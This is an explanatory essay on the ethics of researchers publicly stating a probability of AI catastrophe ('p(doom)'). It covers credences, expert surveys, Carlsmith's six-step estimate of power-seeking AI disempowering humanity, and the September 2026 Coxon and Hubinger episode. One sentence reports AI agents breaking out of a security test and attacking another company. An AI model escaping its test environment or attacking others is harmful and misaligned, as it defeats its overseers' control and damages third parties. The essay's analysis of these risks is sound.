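# Stating a personal probability of AI catastrophe in public: the ethics

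## What p(doom) is and how it reached the public

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. The notation comes from mathematics, where P(A) is the probability of an event A, and "doom" is internet slang for the catastrophe. AI researchers, company heads, journalists and a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission have all given a figure. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* cites two extremes, below 0.01% from Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and 99.999999% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Since 2023 interviewers have asked for the number almost routinely, and people disagree about whether a responsible person should give one.

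### A probability that belongs to a person

Someone looks at the evening sky and says there is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. She is reporting how strongly she believes it will rain, on a scale from 0% (certain it won't) to 100% (certain it will), and she hasn't counted anything to get the number. Philosophers call such a number a personal probability, or a credence.

A bet gives a credence a more precise meaning. Suppose someone with a credence of 0.3 that it will rain tomorrow is offered a ticket that pays £10 if it rains and nothing otherwise. She should consider £3 a fair price (0.3 × £10) and be glad to buy the ticket at £2 or sell it at £4. A friend looking at the same sky may have a credence of 0.5 and price the ticket at £5, without either of them having made an arithmetic mistake.

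An airline accident rate, unlike p(doom), is calculated by dividing the number of accidents by the number of flights. In an invented example, 60 accidents in 30 million flights gives a rate of two per million. Two people with the same records will get the same answer unless someone has miscounted. The rate describes past flights, so anyone who applies it to tomorrow's flight has to judge that tomorrow's flight resembles the earlier ones.

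Personal probabilities can also be checked, given enough of them. If the woman forecasts rain every day for a year, a neighbour can take the days on which she said 30% and see whether it rained on about three in ten. This match between stated chances and results is called calibration. Forecasts of human extinction from AI can't be checked this way, because there are no past cases to count and nobody would survive to check a forecast that came true. Whatever else might support a figure, p(doom) is a credence, even when a famous person states it as a percentage.

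### What "doom" may mean

People use "doom" for at least three outcomes: extinction, in which every human dies; loss of control, in which humans permanently lose power over AI systems, whether or not anyone dies; and catastrophe, which can mean any very large harm and is vague unless the speaker gives a threshold. These outcomes only partly overlap. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus that killed a billion people, that would be a catastrophe, but humans would still be in charge. Humans could also permanently lose control to AI systems that kept them comfortable, without anyone dying.

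Paul Christiano's p(doom) can correctly be reported as 20% or 46%, depending on which outcome counts as doom. Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend), published several estimates together in April 2023. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page of quotations that accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, reprints two of them. He gave a 20% probability that most humans would die within ten years of the building of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% probability that humanity would have "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within the same ten years.

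Christiano's figures are also conditional probabilities, meaning that they assume another event happens, in this case that someone builds powerful AI. A conditional probability can differ a good deal from the unconditional one. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at almost every intellectual task) by 2040, and a 20% chance of extinction if they do. Her unconditional probability of extinction by that route is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. She can say "20%" in one interview and "10%" in the next without having changed her mind.

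### From forum shorthand to interview question

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is probably a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler left in May 2009 on LessWrong, a forum whose members like to put numbers on their beliefs. For years, members and some AI researchers used it as shorthand. People also asked the question without using the term. In 2011, an interviewer on the same forum asked Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, for his probability that badly made AI would lead to human extinction. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2022 poll of machine-learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5% probability to extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI.

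The term spread beyond online forums in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and in May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the technology's dangers. "What's your p(doom)?" became a conversation starter at gatherings in the San Francisco Bay Area. On 6 December, Kevin Roose explained the term to general readers in a New York Times article headlined "Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric".

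Interviewers had already begun asking AI researchers for their p(doom), and the answers were informal and imprecise. In 2023, when an interviewer guessed that his own figure was between 10% and 90%, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, replied that this was "probably the range I would give too". Asked that year for the chance that AI would kill her personally before 2100, Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind said "off the top of my head" that it was "like 20 percent or something". The practice later spread well beyond AI researchers. On Liron Shapira's podcast *Doom Debates*, the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin gave a figure of 12% and the political streamer Destiny gave 5%. Some of the people most worried about AI dislike the practice. *If Anyone Builds It* criticizes people in Silicon Valley for trading the numbers "a bit like baseball cards".

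The table lists eight figures and the occasion on which each speaker gave theirs. It has only a reported figure for LeCun. Evan Hubinger's figure comes from the September 2026 episode, and Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reprinted his post. Dario Amodei's comes from an earlier interview that Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* cited that same month.

| Speaker | Occasion | Figure or wording | Outcome meant | Source |
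|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, DeepMind | LessWrong interview, 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI | If Anyone Builds It |
| Paul Christiano, formerly OpenAI | Own blog, April 2023 | 20% that "most humans die" | Most humans dead within ten years of powerful AI | If Anyone Builds It |
| Yoshua Bengio, Turing Award winner | ABC News (Australia), July 2023 | "around, like, 20 percent probability that it turns out catastrophic" | Catastrophe; no threshold given | If Anyone Builds It |
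| Yann LeCun, then at Meta | Reported April 2024 | Below 0.01% | AI takes over or destroys humanity | TechRadar |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | Public Q&A, June 2024 | "more than 50 percent" | "Existential threat"; no period given | If Anyone Builds It |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Axios interview, September 2025 | 25% that things go "really, really badly" | Not specified | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Post on X, 8 September 2026 | ">10% within the next decade" | AI kills all humans | Hindustan Times |
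| "15", founder of the speech site 15.ai | Post on X, 10 September 2026 | "P(humans are extinct by 2100 due to AI) < 1%" | Extinction by 2100 | The post itself |

Averaging the estimates in that column would be misleading because they are defined differently. Hubinger and the founder of 15.ai name an event and a period, Legg and Christiano measure from an invention that may never come, and Amodei does not say what "badly" covers. Hinton's figure of more than 50% was his own impression. After allowing for the views of colleagues who worry less, he put the risk at 10% to 20%.

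### September 2026

P(doom) estimates had circulated for years before one reached a larger audience than any had before. Events that summer had prepared the public for it. In July OpenAI's agents had broken out of a security test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" the technology.

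On 8 September, Pacific time, a researcher named Jacob Coxon posted seven messages on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that he had resigned that day and that neither company was "acting responsibly". He gave no percentage in any of the messages, but in the third he wrote that those who make AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who chose sensible-sounding words for the press told him in private that they were afraid.

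The percentage came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research. He replied within minutes, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried as *How would AI actually kill us all?* "Jacob is correct here", he said, adding that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" His own estimate was ">10% within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" find one.

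In a second post, Hubinger wrote, "I think the risk from present models is low," and pointed to a risk report in which Anthropic had already said as much. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Coxon made the same distinction on CNN, telling Anderson Cooper, "Right now there's no risk of extinction," in an interview quoted by International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. The "over 10%" was therefore a forecast about machines that did not yet exist, as Hubinger had said from his second post onward.

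Other colleagues backed Coxon without giving a figure. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers "believe their technology could cause human extinction", and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Joe Benton, also a safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Headline writers took up Hubinger's number instead, sometimes incorrectly, as when the Californian broadcaster KEYT gave it as "under 10%".

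Coxon's opening post, which announced his resignation, spread quickly. Axios reported over 110 million views on 9 September, Fortune (2026) over 150 million on the 10th, and the technology blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, 169 million on the 13th. These totals can count the same person several times. Coxon's "kill us all" message had far fewer views, at 24.1 million in the copy that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) embedded around 10 September.

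Earlier warnings of this kind had reached far fewer people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reported 6.1 million views for Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. He thought Coxon's timing explained much of the difference, because Americans had meanwhile turned against data centres. He also raised Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible simply because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience is not evidence for or against what Coxon and Hubinger believed.

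On the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September, Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton whether he, like Hubinger, would put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next ten years above 10%. Hinton replied that humanity had never before made beings that might soon be smarter than itself, and that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%. "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me," he said, according to the transcript in NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, but he immediately added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". When Derbyshire repeated the 10% estimate back to him, Hinton said "Yes", and she responded, "Wow... oh my God."

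Politicians joined in about as quickly. Within roughly 48 hours of Coxon's thread, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former Treasury minister in Britain wanted a treaty on superintelligence. On 13 September Amodei, Hubinger's chief executive, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

According to Axios, many people saw Hubinger's reply as a "nightmare communications gaffe" and many others saw it as deliberate "fear marketing", weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. In a second post, Hubinger explained the figure and did not withdraw it.

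The accusation of marketing came largely from critics of the industry. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* described left-leaning sceptics who dismissed it all as an attempt to scare people. Its writer found that response too easy, though he also thought the probabilities had no basis. Coxon had denied in his thread that this was a stunt, and he had left Anthropic before any of his shares vested. Hubinger still worked there, which complicates how much weight to give his words, but admitting that the company has no plan for its central problem seems an unlikely way to promote its shares.

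Others saw it as plain honesty. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that the person responsible for the work had described its state "on the record and unprompted", and that nobody had leaked the remark or taken it out of context. The computer scientist and author Cal Newport was closer to outrage and titled his response "Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People". Prospect blamed journalists as much as the speakers, saying journalists had assumed that the people who make the technology must know best and had hardly asked where the claims came from.

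Some sceptics see Hubinger's candour as salesmanship, while admirers see it as courage, but even someone who believes he meant every word can doubt that he should have posted it. Axios observed that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. To the public, it sounds like Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The people who would die if Hubinger's fear came true have an interest in knowing that he holds it, but also in not mistaking it for a measurement. Hinton found the figure reasonable but immediately added that nobody knows how to produce a sensible one. Should a person in Hubinger's place give the public a number at all, and if so, what else does he owe the people who hear it?

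## Checking what the number rests on

Boeing's head of safety can use decades of test results and accident records to estimate the chance of a crash. Hubinger had no comparable data for his "over 10%". Anthropic's lack of a plan for aligning a superintelligence is a reason to worry, but it is about as consistent with 2% or 40% as with 10%. What could support such a figure, and how much of that support could another person check?

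### Past cases, theory and judgment

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think very little supports a stated probability of AI catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by pointing to past cases, by deriving the probability from a theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust her judgment. They say all three approaches fail for human extinction from AI.

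To estimate how likely a driver is to crash, an insurer looks at similar drivers, perhaps those in the same city, and narrows the group by age or type of car. Forecasters call such a group a reference class. Choosing one always takes some judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that a different choice might change the insurer's answer by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people as reference classes. None of these involved anyone building a superintelligence or losing control of one, which are the events a forecaster most needs to know about.

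Theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would darken the skies long enough to ruin harvests worldwide. This works because an asteroid is a purely physical system, whereas superintelligence depends on inventions that nobody has made yet and on what companies and governments decide to do. Some researchers have estimated how much computing advanced AI would need by assuming that it must match the human brain. Even if they are right, their estimate doesn't show whether people would stay in control.

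A forecaster with neither past cases nor a theory has only judgment to rely on, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". She can still say 10%, but in their view this only lets her avoid explaining the figure. They also suspect that the usual figures are too high. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and then they work among others who believe the same. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a high p(doom) has become a way for people who work on AI safety to show commitment to the cause.

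Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to extinction forecasts as an academic activity, and they accept that companies and other private decision-makers may find them helpful. They object to governments using the forecasts to justify burdensome restrictions, such as limits on releasing AI models openly. In their view, a government owes an explanation to the people whose freedom it limits, and a bare number isn't an explanation. When they reissued the essay in 2026, they added that they don't accuse forecasters of intending to mislead, though they think the effect is misleading. They favour quantitative forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises a panel of forecasters. Hubinger could accept nearly all of this and still post his figure, as long as he explained how he had reached it.

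Their argument also doesn't show that the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments against restricting AI development, partly because they expect restrictions to raise the risk of extinction. A reader commented on the essay to ask how they could know that if extinction forecasts are as unreliable as they say. The essay partly answers this by putting the burden of justifying a number on whoever wants to limit people's freedom because of it. But someone who thinks the danger is grave could reasonably put the burden of proof on the companies building the technology.

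### Carlsmith's six steps

Some people show how they reached their figure. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, is one of the most detailed attempts. Carlsmith split the question into six claims about the world by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The last two columns of the table show how the result changes if someone disagrees with him by ten percentage points at every step.

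| Claim, supposing those above it are true | Carlsmith | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Making such AI safe from unintended power-seeking is much harder than making an unsafe version that still looks attractive to use | 40% | 30% | 50% |
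| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do great damage (say, over $1 trillion) | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of what humanity's future could have been worth | 95% | 85% | 100% |
| **All six together** | **5.1%** | **1.6%** | **12.7%** |

He multiplies because each probability applies only to the futures left by the previous step. Out of 100 possible futures, people can build the AI in 65, and in 80% of those, or 52, they have strong incentives to. In about 21 of the 52, making it safe is much harder. About 14 of those involve serious damage, humanity loses power in about 5.4 of the 14, and about 5.1 of those count as existential catastrophes. The full calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, which is about 0.05, or 5%.

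Hardly anyone could defend 40% for the third claim against a colleague who preferred 30% or 50%. But lowering the probability at every step by ten points gives a total of 1.6%, and raising it by ten gives 12.7%. That is nearly an eightfold difference, even though nobody has rejected any of the claims. This is an extreme case, since errors in different directions would partly cancel, but an optimist will tend to be optimistic at every step. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note saying that his own estimate had risen to more than 10%, which is near the top of the table's range.

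He had warned readers to expect this. He called the 5% "highly-unstable", asked them to hold his numbers "very lightly", and said his claims were too imprecise for a prediction market. He thought the total was a lower bound for this kind of catastrophe, because AI could seize power even if one of his six claims were false. He also had reasons to suspect it might be too high. His story was a very specific way for things to go, and he had a sense that such visions are generally wrong. Most of the people he talked to about AI were friends and colleagues who worried about it, which is the selection effect that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

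The number of steps can affect the answer. Someone reluctant to go above 90% for any claim can't end above 53% after six steps or 35% after ten, however strong the argument is. A pessimist can make the opposite error by listing the ways humanity might survive and multiplying the chances that each one fails. Four ways, each with an even chance of failing, give a probability of doom of about 6%, but if she forgot a fifth way that was equally good, the right answer was 3%. Carlsmith knew about the bias in his method and added an appendix that restates the argument in fewer steps.

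Even so, anyone who disagrees with Carlsmith can find out where, which they couldn't do if he had given only the final 5%. For example, a critic who expects governments to shut down dangerous systems in time can change the fifth figure from 40% to 10%, which lowers the total to 1.3%. The two of them can then argue about what governments would do.

### How far apart the answers are

A survey of many people might be less fragile than one person's careful estimate, because individual quirks could average out. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has polled AI researchers since 2016. It collected the answers for its latest survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports a median answer of 10%, so about half the researchers gave that much or more. The mean was 18.3%, because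 a minority gave much higher figures. The median in the 2023 survey was 5%.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the 2023 question, which asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A researcher who answered 10% may therefore have thought extinction much less likely. In the study, people attending a Harvard event on the subject answered an adapted version of the question. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, probably in large part because worried people are more likely to attend.

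AI Impacts also faces the problem of self-selection. It emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in leading AI venues, and about 10% replied. Portfolio adds that the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in those venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) found that most groups had replied to the 2023 survey at similar rates. That is some reassurance, although nobody can know what the people who ignored the email think about extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also reported the criticism that the question's framing promotes fear of AI. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, responded in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underrate the method.

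The answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. In 2023 the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on how Grace and her colleagues asked. In the 2022 poll, naming loss of control as the cause raised the typical answer from 5% to 10%. The more specific outcome can't be more likely, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction.

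The same thing happens with dates. In the latest survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but they put the automation of every occupation at 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in 2023 and couldn't explain it. If a change of wording can move a technology's expected arrival by 56 years, we shouldn't expect a percentage for what happens afterwards to be steadier.

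A more elaborate exercise didn't produce agreement either. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts spent months debating with superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. The organisers offered money for persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider it the best exercise of its kind, report that the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. Few people changed their minds, and the organisers later traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went beyond AI.

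The organisers also surveyed the public, who gave far smaller chances when asked for odds ("1 in how many?") than when asked for a percentage. One likely reason is that people who think extinction is almost impossible write 1%, the smallest whole percentage above zero, even though it is ten thousand times as large as one in a million.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives separate answers for slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030. The median expert put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Two people could therefore agree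 about how dangerous each kind of AI would be and still have very different p(doom)s, because they disagree about how fast the technology will improve.

| Who answered | Outcome | Median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment; no period | 5% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | 10% | Portfolio |
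| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| AI experts on the panel, 2026, slow progress | More than a tenth of humanity dead within five years, by 2100 | 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI experts on the panel, 2026, rapid progress | The same | 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |

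Medians also hide extreme estimates. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg said 60% to 80%, others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and others said people know far too little to estimate it. Estimates also differ among people who have worked at the leading companies. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50% for extinction, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly said 70% within three years if governments and companies do nothing to regulate AI or slow it down.

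When people do agree on a number, they may be copying one another. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question, and the typical answer was about 10%. Kauk doesn't treat these answers as independent judgments and thinks the models are probably echoing their training data, which include published polls of experts. People read those polls too, and a researcher who says "10%" in 2026 has almost certainly heard others say it. The tenth person to repeat a figure adds much less evidence than the first.

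### Why survival hardly tests it

Disagreements about the chance of extinction from AI are harder to settle by waiting than disagreements about most forecasts. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of extinction from AI in the next ten years and another gives 10%. If everyone is still alive after ten years, the first forecaster will have given that result a 99% chance and the second 90%, so the evidence will favour the first by 1.1 to 1. Someone who began with equal confidence in the two should then be 52% confident in the first and 48% in the second. If both repeated their forecasts every decade and humanity kept surviving, it would take about 240 years for the evidence to favour the first by ten to one.

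Survival until 2036 would therefore do very little to show that Hubinger was wrong, and his critics shouldn't claim that it does. Nor could he claim much credit for a decade of near misses, unless he had said beforehand what he expected. Bolder forecasts are easier to test. If someone gave extinction a 70% chance within three years and everyone survived, the evidence would favour the 1% forecaster by 0.99 to 0.30, or more than three to one. But Williams's forecast, as reported, applies only if nobody regulates AI or slows it down, so a slowdown would leave it untested.

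Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions isn't enough to make a forecast credible. A record of forecasting elections wouldn't make anyone believe the same person's announcement that aliens will land within a year. They also argue that ordinary ways of scoring forecasts can't detect people who exaggerate rare risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event they forecast, and one always states it, while the other says 1% whenever it is lower, even if it is one in a million. If all true probabilities are equally common, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point.

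A judge could compare them by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each forecast and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that she would need about a trillion forecasts to be confident of picking the better forecaster. A logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, would reduce that to about a hundred million. It also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who said 0% for something that then happened. A forecaster who can't tell whether a risk is one in a thousand or one in a million therefore has a reason to state the higher figure.

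These enormous numbers apply only to overall scores. A judge who looked only at the 1% forecasts would need far fewer. In the same example, events to which the cautious forecaster gave a 1% chance would happen about 0.5% of the time. After 2,000 such forecasts, about ten of the events would have happened instead of the twenty her forecasts implied, and the judge could see that something was wrong. So exaggeration of rare risks is detectable when there are many rare events to count. But a judge would still learn little about anyone's grasp of superintelligence from 2,000 forecasts of floods and coups, and the objection about aliens stands.

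### What forecasters can test instead

People can still put a probability on something that can happen only once. The blogger Scott Alexander has defended such probabilities in principle, and Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him. An election between two particular candidates happens only once, and people still find it meaningful to call one of them the favourite. Narayanan and Kapoor object that someone forecasting extinction has much less to go on than someone forecasting an election.

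Defenders of forecasting answer that people who avoid numbers are estimating anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", and "negligible" is a probability expressed in a word. A minister who divides a budget between asteroids, pandemics and AI has ranked the risks, even if she wrote nothing down. Carlsmith gave numbers partly because he thought they communicated his best guess better than a phrase like "significant risk". These are good reasons to have a figure and let other people examine it, but they don't make the figure more accurate.

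Numbers are also useful for recording how a view changes. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine was 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. Over the same weeks, commentators disagreed about whether Russia would invade. This case is only partly comparable to p(doom), because the forecasters could react to troop movements and the invasion settled the question within months.

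Listeners can check whether a figure is consistent with a person's other beliefs without waiting to see what happens. For example, someone who gives superintelligence a 5% chance can't consistently give extinction by superintelligence a 10% chance. If Hubinger's figure rests entirely on his fear of superintelligence, he must also think superintelligence is more than 10% likely within the decade.

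People with very different p(doom)s usually also disagree about what will happen sooner, and those predictions are easier to test. In an invented case, Ana puts extinction at 10% and Ben puts it at 0.1%. Ana sees an 80% chance that within five years someone will use AI to black out the US power grid for a day, and Ben sees a 1% chance. If the blackout happens, the evidence favours Ana's picture of AI by 80 to 1. If five years pass without one, the evidence favours Ben's by 0.99 to 0.20, or about 5 to 1. An observer would learn far more from either result than from ten years without extinction.

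The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has made forecasts of this kind. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will drive an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public's median was 35%. The panel also predicted the cybercrime losses that Americans will report to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2028 the experts expected $35 billion if AI progress is slow and $50 billion if it is rapid. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes a forecast that anyone can score in a few months. Experts, superforecasters and the public all predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert three to four hours.

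Even forecasts of smaller harms need careful reading. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks, and Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance that within five years AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, apparently describing the same study, reported a 10% chance of more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses over five years, unless people introduce more safeguards. Financial losses alone could meet NDTV's threshold.

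Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a good record of predicting AI milestones is evidence that someone will predict later milestones well. A good record on software tasks and cybercrime bears on Carlsmith's first, second and perhaps fourth claims, but much less on his fifth, that the damage would keep growing until humanity lost power for good. Someone could predict every smaller harm correctly and still be wrong about whether people would prevent the catastrophe. The institute's forecasters disagreed about a similar question. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before a tenth of humanity could die.

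### What a speaker can claim

Hubinger can claim that he believes "over 10%" and has reasons for it. If he sets those reasons out in steps, as Carlsmith did, he can also claim that other people can find his mistakes. But he can't present the figure as a finding of Anthropic's research. The AI Impacts median of 10% doesn't confirm it either, because the researchers surveyed were also guessing, and about a broader outcome with no time limit.

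A speaker can't claim much precision either. If shifting the estimate at each step by ten points can move the result between 1.6% and 12.7%, he may be able to defend "more than one in a thousand" or "nowhere near certain", but not the difference between 10% and 12%. When Vitalik Buterin said 12%, he may have been reporting the number that felt right to him, which is legitimate. But spurious precision, where a figure suggests finer knowledge than its basis supports, could easily lead a listener to think he had ruled out 8%.

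A speaker's authority also varies across the parts of an estimate. Grace and colleagues caution that the AI research experts they survey may lack skill in forecasting and knowledge of the non-technical forces that shape AI. Hubinger's job makes him one of the best-placed people to say whether anyone knows how to make a superintelligence safe. He has no such advantage when he estimates whether governments would step in, or whether AI systems that escaped human control could kill everyone. His "over 10%" combines his knowledge of alignment with guesses about everything else, and nobody can tell from the number alone how much of it is guesswork.

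## Deciding whether to say it: the case for openness

Hubinger could have kept his guess to himself. He couldn't prove it, and Coxon had already given the warning without a number. People who think he was right to speak offer four independent arguments: the public has a right to know, honesty favors saying it, words like "serious risk" are vague, and other people can make use of a figure.

### The right to know

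In a 1961 survey, 90% of American doctors who diagnosed cancer said they would choose not to tell the patient. Some feared, without good evidence, that patients would kill themselves, and others thought treatment was hopeless. Few doctors would defend withholding the diagnosis now. Moore (2018) cites the survey in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust* as a reminder that experts often don't trust lay people.

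The argument for disclosure in AI has two premises: people have a right to know when someone is doing something he believes could kill them, and some of the people building AI believe it could kill everyone. If both premises are true, everyone has a right to know that these builders believe this, even if they are wrong about the danger.

This is a moral right with only limited support in law. Jasanoff (2006) traces the American public's right to know back to the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which let citizens take part in making regulations and receive the information they needed to do so. Later statutes widened the right, but it covers the information behind government decisions, not the private beliefs of a company's employees.

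A critic can also say that the comparison with cancer fails. The doctors in the survey were hiding a diagnosis that another doctor could have confirmed. A doctor with only a hunch that an apparently healthy patient is ill should probably order tests before saying anything, and p(doom) is much closer to a hunch. A cancer patient can also choose a treatment or put her affairs in order, while most people who worry about superintelligence can do little about it except vote.

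Suppose an engineer on a new dam has a hunch that it will fail, and her company keeps filling the reservoir. Unlike a doctor with a hunch about an illness, she works for the company creating the danger. The people downstream should hear about her hunch, and that it is a hunch, because they may want someone else to inspect the dam. Their votes matter too, since a government could stop the work. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* holds that experts owe decision-makers "candid assessments of what they do and do not know", and in a democracy voters are among the decision-makers.

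### Saying in public what one says in private

Someone who tells reporters something milder than he tells his colleagues misleads the reporters about what he thinks. Misleading people about a danger to people's lives is wrong without a very good reason. So he should either tell both groups the same thing or tell the reporters that he won't discuss his own view.

We have mainly Coxon's word that executives and senior researchers hide their worry. He made the claim in a thread that Solnit (2026) quotes in *Yes They Want to Kill Us*, and he named nobody. Marks's remark that senior employees worry more is consistent with the claim but doesn't show that they hide their worry. One executive, Amodei, gave his 25% estimate openly in a press interview.

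Suppose an executive tells friends at dinner that there is a 30% chance AI will kill everyone. The next day he tells a newspaper that AI, like any powerful technology, carries risks that his company takes seriously. The second statement is true but misleading, because he knows readers will conclude that he worries about AI roughly as a carmaker worries about brakes.

The executive could draw a defence from the philosopher Stephen John, who denies in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018) that scientists have any basic duty to be sincere. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, sets out John's reasons before rejecting them. One is that a spokeswoman for a scientific body may have to announce a consensus she personally doubts, and does nothing wrong by doing so. Another is that it could be irresponsible for a scientist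 to announce a belief based on evidence that nobody has reviewed. The executive could say that his 30% is an unreviewed hunch and that the newspaper had asked him as head of the company.

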